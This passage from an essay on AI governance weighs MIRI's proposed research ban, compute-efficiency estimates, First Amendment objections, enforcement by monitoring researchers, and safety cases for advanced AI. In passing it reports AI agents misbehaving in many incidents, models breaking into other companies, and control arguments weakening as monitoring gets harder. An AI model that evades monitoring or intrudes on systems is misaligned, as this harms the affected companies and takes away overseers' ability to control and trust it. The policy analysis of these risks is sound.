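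Their point about who holds the evidence does justify moving part of the burden. If a company has 10,000 records of its agents misbehaving and outsiders have seen five, a rule that makes outsiders prove the danger rewards the company for keeping the other 9,995 private. This is close to the real situation, since the companies are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to MacCarthy and Beier.

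### Free inquiry and the case for restricting it anyway

Defenders of free inquiry object that a ban on research stops people from finding out whether the ban was necessary. MIRI's researchers concede much of this, calling restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that limits on computing power won't work for long without them.

They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take 10²² after t years, where

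3ᵗ = 100, so t ≈ 4.2.

If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years someone could train a model as capable as one at the treaty's limit for illegal training without needing approval. The training would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If a research ban cut the yearly improvement to 1.5-fold, reaching that point would take about 11 years. The transformer architecture alone saved about as much computing power as two ordinary years of progress, and nobody can predict when another discovery like that will come.

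This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts that the limit on training is necessary, but it gives no independent reason to accept that. It is also a much stronger case for restricting research on efficiency than for restricting research on, say, how to read a model's internals, which may add nothing to its capabilities.

### Is building a model a form of speech?

The lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) argues in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* that such restrictions would violate the US Constitution, because writing software is generally protected expression unless the programmer intends to commit a crime or help with one. He was responding to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development under supervision. Byrne sees no evidence for the predicted extinction and says that apocalyptic predictions about new technologies have all been wrong. He also distrusts outside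 evaluators with access to a company's internal systems, because he thinks similar organisations have helped to censor social media.

If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record he cites is weak evidence. His legal argument is stronger, at least for publications. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but gave the government more room to regulate it because code also makes machines do things. Even under that weaker protection, the government has to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural", a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court case about cable television. The US government would therefore bear a heavy burden of proof if it banned publishing a training method, regardless of any treaty.

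Article VIII bans teaching and publishing, which is harder to defend than a limit on running 100,000 chips for three months, since that limit restricts an activity and leaves people free to write about it. The closest American precedent for Article VIII is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens came up with it. The courts have never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

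### Enforcement and foreign rivals

An unenforceable ban mainly restrains people who would have been careful anyway. Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need thousands of specialised chips, but research is much harder to police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and rewarding whistleblowers. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so monitoring most of the critical staff might be feasible.

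But the same document estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and acknowledges that a few of them could work on an alternative kind of AI unnoticed, using ordinary hardware. It argues that a ban could still slow a field down without catching everyone, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. That may be enough if creating the danger requires a large team, but not if it requires only one clever idea. The monitoring would also place a burden on individuals, who would have to account for their work to foreign officials without being suspected of anything.

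One objection to a national ban is that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will overtake them. MIRI's researchers largely agree, estimating that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. The treaty they propose therefore needs both countries to join, and it would use sanctions, and if necessary stronger measures, against states that refused. For the same reason, critics can reasonably ask supporters of a national ban for evidence about what rivals would do.

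The objection that any restriction means losing the race is weaker against a narrow exclusion. If deep loops would make a model 10% cheaper to run, a country that banned them would give up only that saving. It might still lose business to a rival, but an official who raises this objection should have to estimate how much of an advantage the banned method gives.

### Making developers argue for safety

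A safety case places the burden of proof on developers without banning any method by name. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer breaks a main claim, such as "this coding agent won't cause a serious accident inside our company", into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each, and a reviewer then looks for the weakest claim.

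Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Operators have to explain to a regulator how they control the major hazards. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument a developer could use: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

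An argument that depends on many claims can be weaker than it looks. If a case needs three independent claims to be true and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the whole case has only about an 86% chance of being right (0.95³). If the developer instead has two independent arguments, each sufficient alone, and the reviewer is 90% sure of each, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right. But two arguments that rely on the same monitor aren't independent, because both fail if the monitor does.

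As models improve, each kind of argument gets harder to make or needs tools that researchers don't yet have. A developer can hardly claim that its model is unable to do damage once similar models have broken into other companies. Arguments from control depend heavily on monitoring, which is getting harder. To show that a capable model is trustworthy, a developer would want something like a reliable lie detector, and Nanda knows of none. AI advisers would need a safety case of their own. Testing alone isn't enough when the tolerable risk is very small, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million independent trials without a failure.

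If the law requires a convincing case that a model is safe and nobody can make one, the requirement works as a ban on using the model. When the potential harm is extreme, being unable to show that a system is safe is a good reason not to use it, even if the developer isn't at fault. Developers may still call it unfair to require proof that nobody can provide. Unlike a ban on a named method, this restriction ends as soon as a developer produces the missing evidence, without a change in the law.

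The developer could also make a smaller claim, that the model is safe to study in isolation. This requires showing that the containment would hold, but not that the model would behave well among millions of users. Even showing containment would have been difficult for OpenAI in July 2026. If a law demanded a full case for release before any experiment, researchers could never collect the evidence that the case requires.

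The more likely danger may be that regulators accept a bad case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades. The safety case was supposed to put the burden of proof on those who said the aircraft was safe, but they had presumed its safety from the start.
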